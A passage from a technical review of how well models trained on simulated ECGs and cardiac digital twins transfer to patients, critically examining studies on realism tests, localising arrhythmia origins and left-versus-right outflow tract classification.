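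The one remaining discrepancy is that a faster rise in voltage goes with a higher peak in the cell model, whatever the parameters, but not in the patient data. Lawson and colleagues suspect that this apparent misspecification comes from a problem with the data, because the speed of the rise is hard to measure in the laboratory.

Some researchers compare whole waveforms with a single statistic, the maximum mean discrepancy:

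$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(s,s')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,s)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are real signals, $s$ and $s'$ are artificial ones, and $k$ is large when two signals are alike. The result is zero if real signals resemble artificial ones as much as they resemble each other. In principle the measure accounts for combinations, but it doesn't show which part of the waveform is wrong. *Improving Myocardial Infarction Detection via Synthetic ECG Pretraining* (2025) applies the measure to ECGs assembled from bell-shaped bumps. The paper takes the sizes and timings of the bumps from PTB-XL statistics, so some agreement with PTB-XL is built in.

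### Asking cardiologists

In their first expert test, Gillette and colleagues mixed 50 simulated healthy ECGs with 50 from PTB-XL, plotted them like hospital paper charts and asked six clinicians which were simulated. The clinicians were right in 464 of 600 judgements (77.3 percent), compared with about 50 percent expected from guessing. Unanswered cases counted as errors, so accuracy on the answered cases was at least this high. Two cardiologists then judged 100 ECGs, each showing one of five diseases, and were right in 166 of 200 judgements (83 percent).

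These two also had to name the disease, and they were right in 39 percent of the simulated cases and 62 percent of the measured ones. The fair benchmark for the simulations is 62 percent, because even on real recordings they often mistook an infarct, an enlarged left atrium or a delay between atria and ventricles for a normal ECG. The largest differences came from bundle branch blocks, which they often mistook for infarcts when the signals were simulated. Simulated infarcts, however, were easier to diagnose than real ones. The researchers suggest that their simulated disease may be too simple. If so, a network trained on it could miss the less clear-cut signs of disease in patients.

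The clinicians named several flaws: notched QRS complexes, spiked or two-phase T waves, and an R wave (the upward peak of the QRS complex) that did not grow normally from one chest lead to the next. The feature measurements also show a problem with the R wave. In the fourth chest lead, its average height is 1.12 mV in the clinical signals and −0.36 mV in the simulated ones, so the simulated peak is often missing or inverted.

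Simulated ECGs can also be recognized by their lack of realistic noise, which has nothing to do with the heart model. *GenECG* shows how much such clues can matter. It redrew 21,799 real PTB-XL recordings as images and made some look like photographs of paper charts. The heart signals were all real, yet health professionals picked out the artificial images with 63.9 percent accuracy. After the researchers used the professionals' comments to improve the images, accuracy fell to 59.8 percent and then to 53.3 percent, which is compatible with guessing. A simulated ECG could likewise become harder to spot without any improvement in its physiology.

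The six clinicians all judged the same 100 signals, so their 600 judgements aren't independent. The 23-point difference in correct diagnoses is probably real for the two cardiologists who took part. Counting their two judgements of each signal as one gives a rough 95 percent interval of 4 to 42 points. That interval doesn't account for which cardiologists were chosen. Two are too few to show how much cardiologists vary, so the results can hardly establish how large the difference is for cardiologists in general. Each disease had only ten simulated signals, so the results for individual diseases are very weak evidence.

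### Generated ECGs that fooled specialists

Zanchi, Monachino and colleagues got a very different result with generated signals in *Synthetic electrocardiograms for Brugada syndrome* (2025). Brugada syndrome is an inherited disorder with a distinctive ECG pattern and a risk of sudden death. The researchers used recordings from 21 patients to train a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces signals, a second learns to tell them from real ones, and the first is trained to make the second misclassify them. Seven cardiologists, each with more than 15 years of experience, then tried to tell real from generated ECGs in a set of 2,244, half of them generated, and repeated the task at least two hours later. Their average accuracy was 40 percent in the first round and 42 percent in the second.

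In the first round, the readers judged 58 percent of the real ECGs to be real, compared with 78 percent of the generated ones. A habit of answering "real" would have raised both figures equally, so the generated ECGs may have looked more convincing than the patients' own. The difference could also be due to chance, because there were only seven readers and their accuracy varied widely (standard deviation 18 points). Agreement between each reader's two rounds ranged from worse than chance to substantial (Cohen's kappa from −0.12 to 0.80), so at least one cardiologist was reacting consistently to something in the signals.

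Readers in most other tests of generated ECGs also scored near chance, but these tests used few readers or few signals. In *Diffusion-based Conditional ECG Generation with Structured State Space Models* (Alcaraz and colleagues, 2023), one cardiologist labelled 17 of 22 real ECGs and 17 of 22 generated ones as real. In *Reconstructing 12-lead ECG from 3-lead ECG using variational autoencoder*, three cardiologists scored 52, 44 and 44 percent on 50 signals. With only 50 signals, a score of 52 percent is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 38 to 66 percent. *PPGFlowECG* (2025) tested five cardiologists on 100 signals; one reached 65 percent, but the group as a whole stayed near chance.

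The contrast with MedalCare-XL is probably mostly due to how the signals are made. Adversarial training rewards a generator for reproducing whatever makes a signal look real, including noise and the quirks of the recording equipment, which a wave equation doesn't produce. But an ECG can look real to a specialist and still have the wrong label, and generating more ECGs doesn't add to the 21 patients the generator learned from.

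### Why realism and usefulness can come apart

A network receives every sample of every lead, so it can use differences too small for a cardiologist to see on a printed curve. Pilia and colleagues suspected that their networks for locating the start of a beat had learned details that exist only in simulated signals. They used singular value decomposition to break the signals into basic patterns and removed those absent from most of the training data. After retraining, median errors on patients fell by 4 to 7 mm, although errors on simulated hearts rose slightly. Experts can also miss artificial differences between diagnoses, such as those produced by the two methods of calculating P waves in MedalCare-XL, because each signal may look normal by itself.

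Simulated signals that are easy to tell from real ones can also train an accurate classifier. Doste, Lozano and colleagues (2022), in *Training machine learning models with synthetic data improves the prediction*, trained a classifier entirely on noise-free ECGs, which a clinician would easily recognize as simulated. It reached 86 percent accuracy on 334 patients. For such a task, the simulation has to reproduce how the signal differs between classes. If beats from two regions of the heart differ in the same way in simulation and in patients, an unrealistic T wave may do no harm.

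Expert review can still help by removing bad examples. In *Accurate detection of paroxysmal atrial fibrillation with certified-GAN and neural architecture search*, a physician removed unsuitable generated ECGs, and the classifier learned noticeably better from the rest. *Graph-Based ECG Synthesis with Activation-Consistency Certification and Diagnostics-Aware Morphology Curation* describes an automatic version for simulated signals, which checks that the activation times are consistent and that the waveform meets set criteria. Strict screening is a problem, though, if it discards signals that are unusual but possible. The generator in the certified-GAN study already failed to produce suitable outliers.

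### Can a network tell them apart?

A more direct check is to train a classifier to separate real signals from artificial ones. As *Synthetic ECG Generation for Data Augmentation and Transfer Learning in Arrhythmia Classification* (2024) explains, 50 percent accuracy means the classifier can't distinguish them, and accuracy near 100 percent means it can tell them apart almost perfectly. The test signals should come from patients and heart models that the classifier hasn't seen, because otherwise it may just recognise individuals.

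*One Frame, Full Heartbeat* (2026) describes a generative network that produces MRI sequences of a beating heart. The researchers trained a small classifier to tell real images from generated ones, using images from 45 patients. It achieved an AUC of 0.64, meaning that it ranked a random real image and a random generated one correctly 64 percent of the time. The AUC was 0.72 in the middle of the contraction and 0.57 late in the cycle, which fits the researchers' earlier observation that the generated hearts contracted slightly too little. They treat 0.64 as an upper limit on how well this classifier could separate the images because of flaws in the generated ones, since leftover processing differences could only have helped it. A larger classifier might still have found more differences.

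The published validation of MedalCare-XL includes no such test. A classifier could probably separate the simulated signals from the real ones in PTB-XL almost perfectly, since the simulated signals' lack of electrical interference could be enough to tell them apart. The score would be more informative if researchers first filtered both sets the same way and then examined which leads and parts of the beat the classifier relied on.

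Separation can also have causes other than wrong physics. *A unified framework for geometry-independent operator learning in cardiac electrophysiology simulations* (2025) compares two cohorts of simulated atria. Activation maps for the same pacing site formed separate clusters in the two cohorts, which the researchers attribute to differences in anatomy, image acquisition or processing. The shift measurably affected how well a model trained on one cohort worked on the other.

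Researchers can also use the classifier to improve the signals, as in *SimGANs* (2020), which combines adversarial training with the equations of an ECG simulator. After that, the classifier's score is no longer an independent check.

### Do real signals fall inside the simulated range?

A simulated set may be easy to separate from clinical recordings because it contains thousands of unusual hearts, and yet include a close match for every patient. To check for such matches, researchers can start from each real signal and look for its nearest simulated neighbour. *A Usable GAN-Based Tool for Synthetic ECG Generation in Cardiac Amyloidosis Research* (2026) proposes a measure of this kind for generated ECGs:

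$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\min_j d(x_i, s_j) \le q_{95}\right]$$

The formula uses the distance $d$ from each of $n$ real beats $x_i$ to the closest artificial beat $s_j$. A real beat counts as covered if this distance is no larger than $q_{95}$, the 95th percentile of the distances between real beats. If that percentile is taken over all pairs, the threshold is lenient, because two real beats can be very different. Using only the distance from each real beat to its nearest real neighbour would give a stricter threshold.

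In *Generating patient-specific computational models with point cloud data*, Nataren Moran, Abdala and Griffith (2026) worked in the opposite direction, comparing simulated signals with real ones. They simulated electrograms, signals recorded inside the heart, for the left atria of two patients and paired them with 606 and 855 recorded ones. They summarised the shapes of the recorded signals by a few principal components, the main directions in which they vary, and sorted them into three clusters. The simulated signals lay about five times as far as the recorded signals from the centre of the cluster containing their recorded counterpart, and about 60 percent were closest to a different cluster. The researchers judge that the simulated signals mostly fit within the recorded range, but these distances suggest a looser match. A training set would also need a check that real signals have simulated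 matches, since the simulations could all resemble real signals and still leave many patients without a match.

A simulator can also misrepresent real signals even when its parameter ranges cover the real patients. Wehenkel, Manduchi and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-based Inference for Cardiovascular Models*, trained networks on simulated pulse waveforms and tested them on 547 intensive-care patients, keeping only those whose heart rate and ejection time (how long the left ventricle pumps out blood in each beat) lay within the simulated ranges. The networks estimated heart rate well, but their estimates of ejection time were about as inaccurate as guesses from the prior that ignored the waveform. The reference values for ejection time were imperfect estimates from ECGs. But the networks' estimates transferred best when the researchers assumed high noise, and they concluded that the simulator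 badly misrepresents how ejection time affects the waveform.

A trained network's uncertainty can also help identify real signals that differ from the simulated ones. In *Leveraging Cardiovascular Simulations for In-Vivo Prediction of Cardiac Biomarkers*, a network trained on about 80,000 simulated people was most uncertain about heart rate when a real waveform was very noisy or had a shape that the simulator couldn't reproduce. Leaving out the uncertain predictions reduced the average error. This check can fail because networks are often overconfident on unfamiliar inputs.

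An impossible output can reveal a mismatch between simulated and real signals even when the correct answer is unknown. Pilia and colleagues used a separate network to find when activation of the ventricles began. For most of the patients' signals, it put the start before the beginning of the recording. They suspect that clinicians had trimmed the recordings too tightly.

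## Testing on patients: locating where an abnormal heartbeat starts

In patients with pacemakers, researchers can measure the sim-to-real gap for locating where a heartbeat starts, because they know the true location almost exactly. The pacemaker starts the beat at its electrode, and a CT scan shows where that electrode is. Pilia and colleagues trained networks only on simulated signals, then tested them on 67 such beats from 37 patients.

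### The simulated beats and the two networks

The researchers drew 1,000 ventricular shapes from a statistical model built on MRI scans of more than 1,000 people. They sampled each shape coefficient evenly between −3 and 3 standard deviations so that the networks would also work on unusual hearts. In each heart, they started beats from about 590 points on the inner and outer surfaces, calculated how each beat spread with an eikonal model, and varied the conduction speed between 0.4 and 1.2 metres per second. They placed each heart in the same torso in three positions, tilting it by up to 20 degrees and shifting it by up to 20 mm in each direction. This produced about 1.8 million body-surface maps, which are recordings from many electrodes around the chest (200 here) instead of the usual 12 leads.

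To make the simulated signals more like clinical recordings, the researchers added white noise, muscle noise and baseline drift, then applied a typical clinical filter. The muscle noise and baseline drift came from real recordings. They divided each electrode's signal by its own peak so that torso size would matter less. They cut off each signal at a random point up to 100 milliseconds after the ventricles had finished activating, because the exact end of activation is unknown in a patient.

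The data were split by heart shape, with 700 hearts for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. The test hearts were not used in training, but they came from the same shape model as the training hearts and sat in the same torso.

One network finds the start and end of activation and crops the signal. Two others then locate the beat's starting point using four coordinates: the position between apex and base, the angle around the ventricle, the ventricle (left or right) and the surface (inner or outer). The same values mark corresponding places in hearts of different shapes, so a doctor without a scan of the patient can view the result on an average heart.

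The coordinate network outputs one position, whereas the ranking network can give high scores to two distant places when both fit the signal. The ranking network uses a coarse surface of 540 triangles with 303 corners in total. The training label for each beat divides a total weight of 1 among the three corners of the triangle where the beat starts, with more weight on nearer corners. If the beat starts in the middle of the triangle, each corner gets a third. The network outputs a weight for each of the 303 corners, and the triangles are ranked as candidate sites by the sum of their corner weights.

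### Errors in simulation and in patients

The researchers measured localisation error as the shortest path through the heart muscle. The last two columns show the results with an added filter, which is explained below.

| | Ranking network | Coordinate network | Ranking, filtered | Coordinate, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median error, simulated | 1.5 mm | 2.3 mm | 2.0 mm | 2.6 mm |
| Median error, patients | 47.0 mm | 37.0 mm | 40.3 mm | 32.6 mm |
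| Interquartile range, patients | 52.2 mm | 30.8 mm | 47.1 mm | 25.3 mm |
| Correct ventricle, patients | 67% | 72% | 82% | 85% |
| Correct surface, patients | 64% | 67% | 63% | 82% |

The ranking network did better than the coordinate network in simulation but worse in patients, so choosing between them on simulated signals alone would have meant picking the wrong one for these patients. The two networks probably fail in different ways. When the ranking network scores the wrong candidate highest, that candidate can be on the far side of the heart. The coordinate network, as in the example of the thrown ball, tends towards a compromise between the candidates, which limits how far off it can be. The ranking network's wider spread of errors fits this explanation. Still, with only 67 beats and errors this scattered, the 10 mm difference between the medians could be due to chance.

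Both networks identified the ventricle and the surface correctly in more than 99 percent of simulated beats. Before filtering, they chose the wrong ventricle for roughly three in ten of the patients' beats. Some errors were as large as 110 mm.

The patients' beats also covered only a small part of what the networks had trained on. Pacemaker electrodes usually sit in a few standard places, such as the tip of the right ventricle, so the test provides little evidence of accuracy elsewhere. Pilia and colleagues also point out that a pacemaker started all of these beats, so they don't know how well the method would work on beats that start by themselves in diseased tissue.

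### A filter added after the first results

The filter is the one that Pilia and colleagues used to remove details found only in simulated signals. Singular value decomposition orders the basic patterns $v_1, v_2, \dots$ by how much each contributes to the training signals as a whole. Keeping only the first $k$ turns a signal $x$ into

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} (v_i^{\top} x)\, v_i$$

They filtered the clinical signals in the same way before testing the retrained networks on them.

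The patterns come from the simulated signals alone, so the filter removes whatever is rare in the simulation, whether or not it occurs in patients. It can't remove an unrealistic feature that nearly all the simulated signals share, such as an effect of using the same torso throughout. This may be one reason the filter helped so little in patients.

Offering several candidates reduced the error much more. The researchers took the ranking network's three best candidates, leaving out neighbours of sites already chosen, and counted only the distance from the closest one to the true site. The median error fell from 47.0 to 30.9 mm without the filter and from 40.3 to 20.0 mm with it. (The paper's text gives 32.6 mm as the starting point for the second comparison, but according to its own table that is the coordinate network's error.)

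The 20 mm median is hard to interpret because it uses the closest of three candidates, and only someone who already knows the true site can tell which one that is. A doctor would therefore have to examine up to three places. Any three guesses spread over the heart will also do better than one by this measure, and the paper doesn't compare the result with, for example, the network's first choice plus two random sites. The researchers advise caution because networks of this kind are often overconfident and the ranking may not be trustworthy.

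The filter was also a response to the clinical results. Pilia and colleagues did not use patient data to calculate it or to retrain the networks, so the test set influenced only the decision to try it, but that decision meant the 67 beats were no longer a completely independent test. The errors of 47.0 and 37.0 mm are more reliable estimates of what simulated training achieved, and the filtered results need confirmation in other patients.

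KIT (2023), the Karlsruhe university where most of the researchers worked, announced in a press release that the method had found the correct origin in 82 percent of clinical cases. In the paper, 82 percent is how often the filtered coordinate network chose the correct surface, inner or outer. An estimated origin could be on the correct surface and still be several centimetres off.

### Possible causes of the gap

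Pilia and colleagues could not determine why their networks did so much worse in patients. They suggest three possible causes: simplifications in the simulator, clinical recordings that had been trimmed too tightly, and diseases that the simulated hearts lacked. These could all have affected the same recordings, so a single test on patients can't show how many millimetres of error each one added. The filter's modest success is some evidence that the simulator's simplifications contributed.

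The simplifications include the eikonal model and a torso with uniform conductivity outside the heart. The researchers needed both to produce 1.8 million maps in a reasonable time. They used a single torso, reasoning that its shape mainly affects signal size, which they rescale anyway.

Simulations by Monaci and colleagues in 2021 suggest that what lies inside the torso can matter more. They trained a network on one detailed torso and tested it on altered versions. Its mean error was about 4 mm on the original torso. Simplifying the torso to lungs in an otherwise uniform body raised the error to 14 mm. Giving the surrounding tissue the conductivity of pure fat raised it to between 18 and 21 mm, depending on the lungs.

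They also moved the ECG electrodes, mostly by about 5 cm, which raised the error to between 16 and 25 mm. A similar problem may also have contributed to the error in the study by Pilia and colleagues, though they don't discuss it. Their networks need signals from 200 fixed positions on the simulated torso, but the patients had different bodies and wore their electrodes in different places. The researchers therefore projected the standard positions onto each patient's torso and estimated the voltages there from the nearest measurements. An inaccurate projection would have much the same effect as misplaced electrodes. Their networks should tolerate this better than the one in the 2021 study, because the hearts in their training set varied in position. But the projection used the height of the patient's heart, taken from a CT scan. The method is intended for use without a scan, so a clinic would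 have to estimate that height and might get larger errors.

The patients' hearts also differed from the simulated ones. All 37 patients had pacemakers for cardiac resynchronisation, a treatment for heart failure in which the device coordinates the two ventricles, whereas the simulated shapes came from scans of healthy people. The simulated conduction speeds covered a wide range, but a single factor scaled the speed across the whole heart, so conduction could not be slow in just one damaged region. In a failing heart with a scar, the electrical wave may have to go around such a region or pass slowly through it, which changes the signals on the skin.

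Sánchez, Llorente-Lipe and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing premature ventricular contraction localization through electrocardiographic imaging and cardiac digital twins*, give an idea of how much a wrong conduction speed can matter. They use electrocardiographic imaging, which reconstructs activity on the heart surface from many skin electrodes, and compare the map with 618 simulated beats. They then refine the position with further simulations until the calculated ECG matches the recorded one. The mean error on simulated test beats was 7.8 mm when the speed in most of the muscle was 0.7 metres per second, the value used for the 618 beats, and 20.8 mm when it was 0.4 metres per second. Slow conduction alone can therefore add more than a centimetre to the error. This result can't be transferred directly to the networks of Pilia and colleagues, because they trained on many speeds and this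 method assumes one.

### Training on the patient's own torso

Monaci, Qian and colleagues (2022), from the London group behind the electrode experiments, measured how much it helps to include the patient's anatomy in training. In *Non-invasive localization of post-infarct ventricular tachycardia exit sites to guide ablation planning*, they studied tachycardias that circle around an old infarct. They tried to locate the exit site, where the wave leaves the slow channel through the scar and spreads to the rest of the ventricles.

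The researchers built five torso models from CT scans and simulated about 3,000 paced beats in each, along with a smaller number of tachycardias, which take longer to compute. They trained a network on the paced beats, then retrained part of it on the tachycardias. When the first stage included paced beats from the test torso, the mean error on that torso's tachycardias was 9.6 mm. When neither stage included any signals from the test torso, the mean error rose to 16.6 mm, and the error was higher for all five torsos.

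Both figures come from simulated tachycardias, so the 7 mm loss of accuracy is due to new anatomy alone and doesn't include any mismatch between simulation and reality. The loss was smaller, 2.7 mm, for signals from an implanted defibrillator, perhaps because its electrodes are closer to the heart and less affected by the rest of the body. Pilia and colleagues had errors under 3 mm on held-out hearts, but they used 1,000 heart shapes, many more electrodes, simpler beats and the same torso for training and testing. Five torsos give a network few examples of how bodies differ.

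Monaci and colleagues tested their network on one patient, whose artificial heart valves ruled out the usual catheter access and who received targeted radiation instead. Cardiologists divide the left ventricle into 17 segments, and the doctors aimed the radiation at segments 9 and 10. The network placed the exit site in segment 11, or in segment 15 after the researchers added simulated beats from a model of this patient to the training set. Both predictions were outside the target but next to it, and the researchers describe them as consistent with the target.

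The reference in this case is weak too. The doctors chose the target partly using electrocardiographic imaging, which is calculated from the same kind of vest recording that supplied the network's ECG. An error in the recording could therefore have affected both the prediction and the reference. No catheter measurement from inside the ventricle was available to check them against.

### Later tests on patients

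Some researchers use the twin to find the source without a neural network. In pace mapping, a cardiologist stimulates the heart at various points until the ECG looks like the one recorded during the arrhythmia. Campos, Wijesuriya and colleagues (2024) simulated this process in *In silico pace mapping identifies pacing sites*. They built a model of each patient's ventricles and torso from CT, simulated beats from 1,000 random sites, and chose the site whose signals correlated best with the clinical recording.

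When the pacemaker stimulated the left ventricle, the chosen site was 9.5 mm from the true one using a 252-electrode vest and 12.2 mm using the ordinary ECG, compared with 30.8 mm for electrocardiographic imaging. When it stimulated the tip of the right ventricle, the errors were 26.1 mm with the vest and 30.9 mm with the ECG, no real improvement on imaging. The models had the patient's own anatomy and were aligned with the actual electrodes, and the method used no network that could have learned artefacts of the simulation, so the right-ventricular errors must have had another source, such as how the model conducts the wave. Only six recordings were of left-ventricular pacing, so the good result there is preliminary.

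The same group later reported less accurate results in two conference abstracts from 2025. In *Clinical validation of in-silico pace-mapping for non-invasive guidance in ablation planning*, Campos, Rohrer and colleagues tested 51 pacing sites in three patients, using models that included scars. The median error was 26.6 mm overall, and 13.7, 24 and 43 mm in the individual patients. *Validation of In-silico Pace Mapping for Guiding Ventricular Tachycardia Ablation* describes models of 15 patients with diseased heart muscle and gives a median error of 19.5 mm for 12 of them. The two groups of patients may overlap. Here the true sites came from the mapping system used during ablation, which allows many sites per patient.

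Sánchez and colleagues also tried their method on one patient, a 42-year-old woman with extra beats from the left ventricle. The error was 15.5 mm, compared with 36.8 mm for imaging alone. They describe a larger clinical study by Krummen and colleagues, whose method searches a library of simulated arrhythmias and is the basis of the commercial vMap system. That method's median error was 11 mm, and half of the errors were between 5 and 21 mm.

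Methods trained on real recordings have had errors similar to the best of these. *Advancements in artificial intelligence for the localization of premature ventricular contraction origins* (Wang, Pei and Cai, 2026) cites a 2017 study by Sapp and colleagues with an average error of 12 mm in the left ventricle. Pilia and colleagues cite another study with an error of 10.9 mm, also in the left ventricle only, and admit they had not expected their own networks to do so much worse. They also cite Alawad and Wang, who had errors of about 30 mm despite using each patient's geometry and adapting their model to clinical signals.

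Most models trained on patients predict the region where the abnormal heartbeat starts, rather than a position in millimetres. *Localization of cardiac ablation targets through ECG-AI (LOCATE)* describes a model trained on over 200,000 extra beats from more than 42,000 patients, but the model only assigns the source to one of two or four regions. *Artificial intelligence-guided localization of PVC origins from 12-Lead ECG* (2026) also sorts sources into four anatomical categories.

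Comparisons between studies need some care. A method restricted to the left ventricle can't place the origin in the wrong ventricle, which removes many of the largest errors. Some researchers report mean errors and others medians, and they also measure distance differently. In the simulations of Sánchez and colleagues, the error of electrocardiographic imaging in the septum was 29.8 mm measured in a straight line but 49.3 mm measured through the muscle, because a straight line can cut across the blood-filled chamber. A difference of a few millimetres may therefore not show that one method is better than another, but the difference between 11 and 37 mm is too large to explain by the choice of distance alone.

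### How small the error needs to be

The accuracy needed depends on what the doctor does with the estimate, and there is no agreed threshold. Monaci and colleagues (2021) give the width of ablation catheter tips as 4 to 8 mm and the smallest typical lesion size as about 8.5 mm. To destroy the right tissue without further searching, a doctor would need an estimate accurate to within a few millimetres, which none of these methods has achieved in patients.

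A less accurate estimate can still tell the doctor where to begin mapping. Its value depends partly on how much area is left to search. With a median error of 32.6 mm, a circle of that radius around the predicted site contains the true site half the time. On a flat surface, that circle covers 33 square centimetres, about 60 times the area of a lesion 8.5 mm across. With a median error of 10 mm, the circle covers about 3 square centimetres, or five to six lesions. The estimate could save considerable time with a 10 mm error, but probably saves little with a 32.6 mm error.

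For tachycardias after an infarct, Monaci and colleagues suggest that an error of up to 17 mm may be useful, because doctors often ablate a large area anyway. The argument is reasonable, but the limit is just above the 16.6 mm error their own network achieved on new torsos. They also present this as an improvement on older methods that only name a region of more than 10 square centimetres. If that region were a circle of 10 square centimetres, a method that always named the right region and pointed to its centre would be off by only about 12 mm on average. An error of 17 mm is therefore about as useful as naming the right part of the ventricle. Campos and colleagues describe their median error of 19.5 mm as clinically relevant precision, which seems fair only for such rough guidance.

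An error in millimetres also doesn't show whether the doctor would choose the right route to the source. The route depends on whether the source is in the left or right ventricle and on the inner or outer surface. Two points on opposite sides of the ventricular wall may be only a centimetre apart and still require different procedures. In the study by Pilia and colleagues, even the filtered coordinate network placed the source in the wrong ventricle in 15 percent of the patients' beats and on the wrong surface in 18 percent.

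During a catheter procedure, the doctor can correct a poor estimate by measuring from inside the heart, though this takes some time. When the treatment is radiation, as in the clinical case of Monaci and colleagues, doctors don't check the estimate this way, so the same error could lead them to treat healthy muscle and leave the source intact.

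## Testing on patients: sorting arrhythmias by their source region

Some treatment decisions depend only on the region where an arrhythmia starts. For example, before an ablation in the outflow tracts, the doctor needs to know whether the source is on the left or the right, because the risk and duration of the procedure differ greatly between the two. The outflow tracts are the passages through which the ventricles pump blood into the great arteries. Abnormal ventricular beats in an otherwise healthy heart most often start there, and in 70 to 80 percent of these cases the source is on the right.

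### Left or right outflow tract

Doste and colleagues trained a classifier for this decision on 2,496 simulated ECGs. They built models of 16 patients' ventricles from CT scans and simulated beats starting from 12 sites in each, seven in the left outflow tract and five in the right. This gave 192 different beats, and they calculated the ECG of each one for 13 placements of the chest electrodes. They placed all 16 hearts in the same torso model, and none of the hearts had a scar or other structural disease.

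The researchers cut out the QRS complex, rescaled it and described it in two ways. The "raw" version keeps ten evenly spaced voltages per lead. The other uses 356 measured features, such as the largest voltage in a lead or the area between two leads.

Their classifier is a support vector machine, which treats each ECG as a point in space, with one dimension for every number that describes it. It looks for the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. Doste and colleagues used a type that allows curved boundaries. For a new ECG $x$, it calculates

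$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, y_i\, e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x_i \rVert^2} + b$$

and the sign of $f(x)$ gives the side. Each $x_i$ is a training ECG, and $y_i$ is +1 if its beat came from the left and −1 if it came from the right. The exponential is close to 1 when the new ECG resembles $x_i$ and close to 0 when it doesn't, and $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls off. Training determines the offset $b$ and the weights $\alpha_i$, which are zero for ECGs far from the boundary. This is not deep learning. A deep network learns its own features through many layers, whereas here the researchers chose the numbers that describe each ECG.

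The test patients were 334 people from a hospital in Ningbo, China, and 31 from one in Barcelona. For the Barcelona patients, the true source was the place where ablation had eliminated the arrhythmia. The accuracies reported for patients are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracy on left-sided cases and the accuracy on right-sided cases. Because 257 of the 334 Ningbo patients had a right-sided source, a classifier that always predicted "right" would be correct for 77 percent of them, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.50.

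| Training data | Input | Cross-validation | 334 patients | 31 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated | Raw | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Simulated | 356 features | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Simulated | 10 best features | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| 334 patients | Raw | 0.88 | – | 0.57 |
| 334 patients | 356 features | 0.92 | – | 0.76 |
| 31 patients | Raw | 0.62 | 0.84 | – |
| 31 patients | 356 features | 0.60 | 0.74 | – |
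| Simulated + 334 patients | Raw | 0.90 | – | 0.71 |
| Simulated + 334 patients | 356 features | 0.96 | – | 0.81 |
| Simulated + 31 patients | Raw | 0.95 | 0.86 | – |
| Simulated + 31 patients | 356 features | 0.97 | 0.85 | – |

The cross-validation column shows accuracy on the same kind of data as the training set. The researchers divided the data into five parts, trained on four and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They also tripled the simulated set by blending pairs of its ECGs. This raised cross-validated accuracy to 0.98 for both the raw signals and the full feature set, but hardly changed the results on patients.

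With these two inputs, the sim-to-real gap was 0.10 to 0.12 on the Ningbo patients. On the Barcelona patients, it was 0.13 or 0.14 with the features and at least 0.25 with the raw signals. The simulated accuracy is probably too high, which inflates the gap. Doste and colleagues don't say whether they kept each heart's signals together when they divided the data. If they divided the signals at random, nearly every test ECG had a counterpart in the training set that came from the same beat and differed only in electrode placement.

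The classifier with only ten features was the least accurate of the three in simulation but the most accurate on the Ningbo patients, where its gap was negative. As with the two networks of Pilia and colleagues, the model that did best in simulation was not the best for these patients. With fewer features, the classifier may have learned fewer details that exist only in the simulation. On the Barcelona patients, however, the classifier with the full feature set was more accurate.

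Sorting arrhythmias by region is much easier than locating their source, because an estimate far from the true source still counts as correct if it is on the correct side. This partly explains why these accuracies look much better than the localisation errors of several centimetres in the previous tests. Pilia and colleagues' unfiltered networks chose the correct ventricle for about 70 percent of patients' beats, which is not far below the weaker results here. Doste and colleagues' patients also resembled the simulated hearts more closely. Their arrhythmias are typical of structurally healthy hearts, whereas Pilia and colleagues' patients had heart failure.

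The raw-signal results may be slightly too favourable because of how the researchers chose the leads. They trained 4,095 classifiers, one for every possible combination of the 12 leads, and scored them on the two groups of patients to find the most informative leads. The second chest lead, V2, came out best. According to the paper's abstract, they kept the best leads for training. If they chose those leads from this ranking, the test patients influenced the classifier.

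### Did simulated data beat real data?

Doste and colleagues conclude that a classifier trained on simulated ECGs can outperform one trained on real ECGs, especially when the real ones come from another hospital. They attribute this to the simulated signals being more varied and free of bias from any one hospital's equipment. In their table, the classifiers trained on simulated ECGs did better in all four comparisons between classifiers with the same kind of input.

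However, some of the differences are small. On the Ningbo patients, the raw-signal classifier reached 0.86 after training on 2,496 simulated ECGs and 0.84 after training on 31 real ones. Three of the 77 left-sided patients could account for that difference. The advantage of simulation was larger with the full feature set (0.85 against 0.74), but someone with only the 31 real ECGs could have used the raw signals instead and reached 0.84.

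On the Barcelona patients, training on simulated signals reached 0.84 with the features, compared with 0.76 for training on the 334 real ECGs. Since 17 patients had right-sided arrhythmias and 14 had left-sided ones, this difference amounts to two or three people. With the raw signals, simulated training reached 0.71 and real training 0.57, a difference of four or five people. Simulated training did better in all four comparisons, but these are not four independent confirmations because they come from only two groups of patients.

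The choice of test patients mattered at least as much as the choice of training data. The Barcelona patients were hard to classify. Even a model trained on other patients from the same group scored only 0.60 to 0.62 in cross-validation. Yet a classifier trained on the same 31 Barcelona ECGs did well in Ningbo, so poor training data can't fully explain the low scores in Barcelona. Doste and colleagues point to the group's small size and variable signals.

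The comparison also provides little evidence about whether simulation would help a hospital with many labelled ECGs of its own, so the case for simulation is strongest where local labels are scarce. Within the Ningbo group, classifiers trained on real ECGs had cross-validated accuracies of 0.88 and 0.92, at least as high as any simulation-trained classifier achieved on those patients. Doste and colleagues also cite an accuracy of 0.97 for an earlier model trained only on clinical data, though they suspect that its 1.6 million input features would make it generalise badly.

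Training on simulated and real ECGs together gave better results than training on real ECGs alone in every comparison, but never better results than training on simulated ECGs alone. Adding the 31 Barcelona ECGs to the simulated ones didn't change the results on the Ningbo patients, which is unsurprising because they made up about 1 percent of the combined training set. Adding the 334 Ningbo ECGs, which made up about 12 percent of the combined set, left the raw-signal result on the Barcelona patients at 0.71 and lowered the result with features from 0.84 to 0.81, a difference of about one patient.

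In many of the Barcelona errors, the classifier placed a left-sided source on the right. Doste and colleagues traced these errors to variations in left-sided signals that their simulations could not reproduce. More simulated beats of the same kind would not have helped with these patients. The researchers suggest simulating more torsos, heart shapes and starting sites, and varying the conduction speed.

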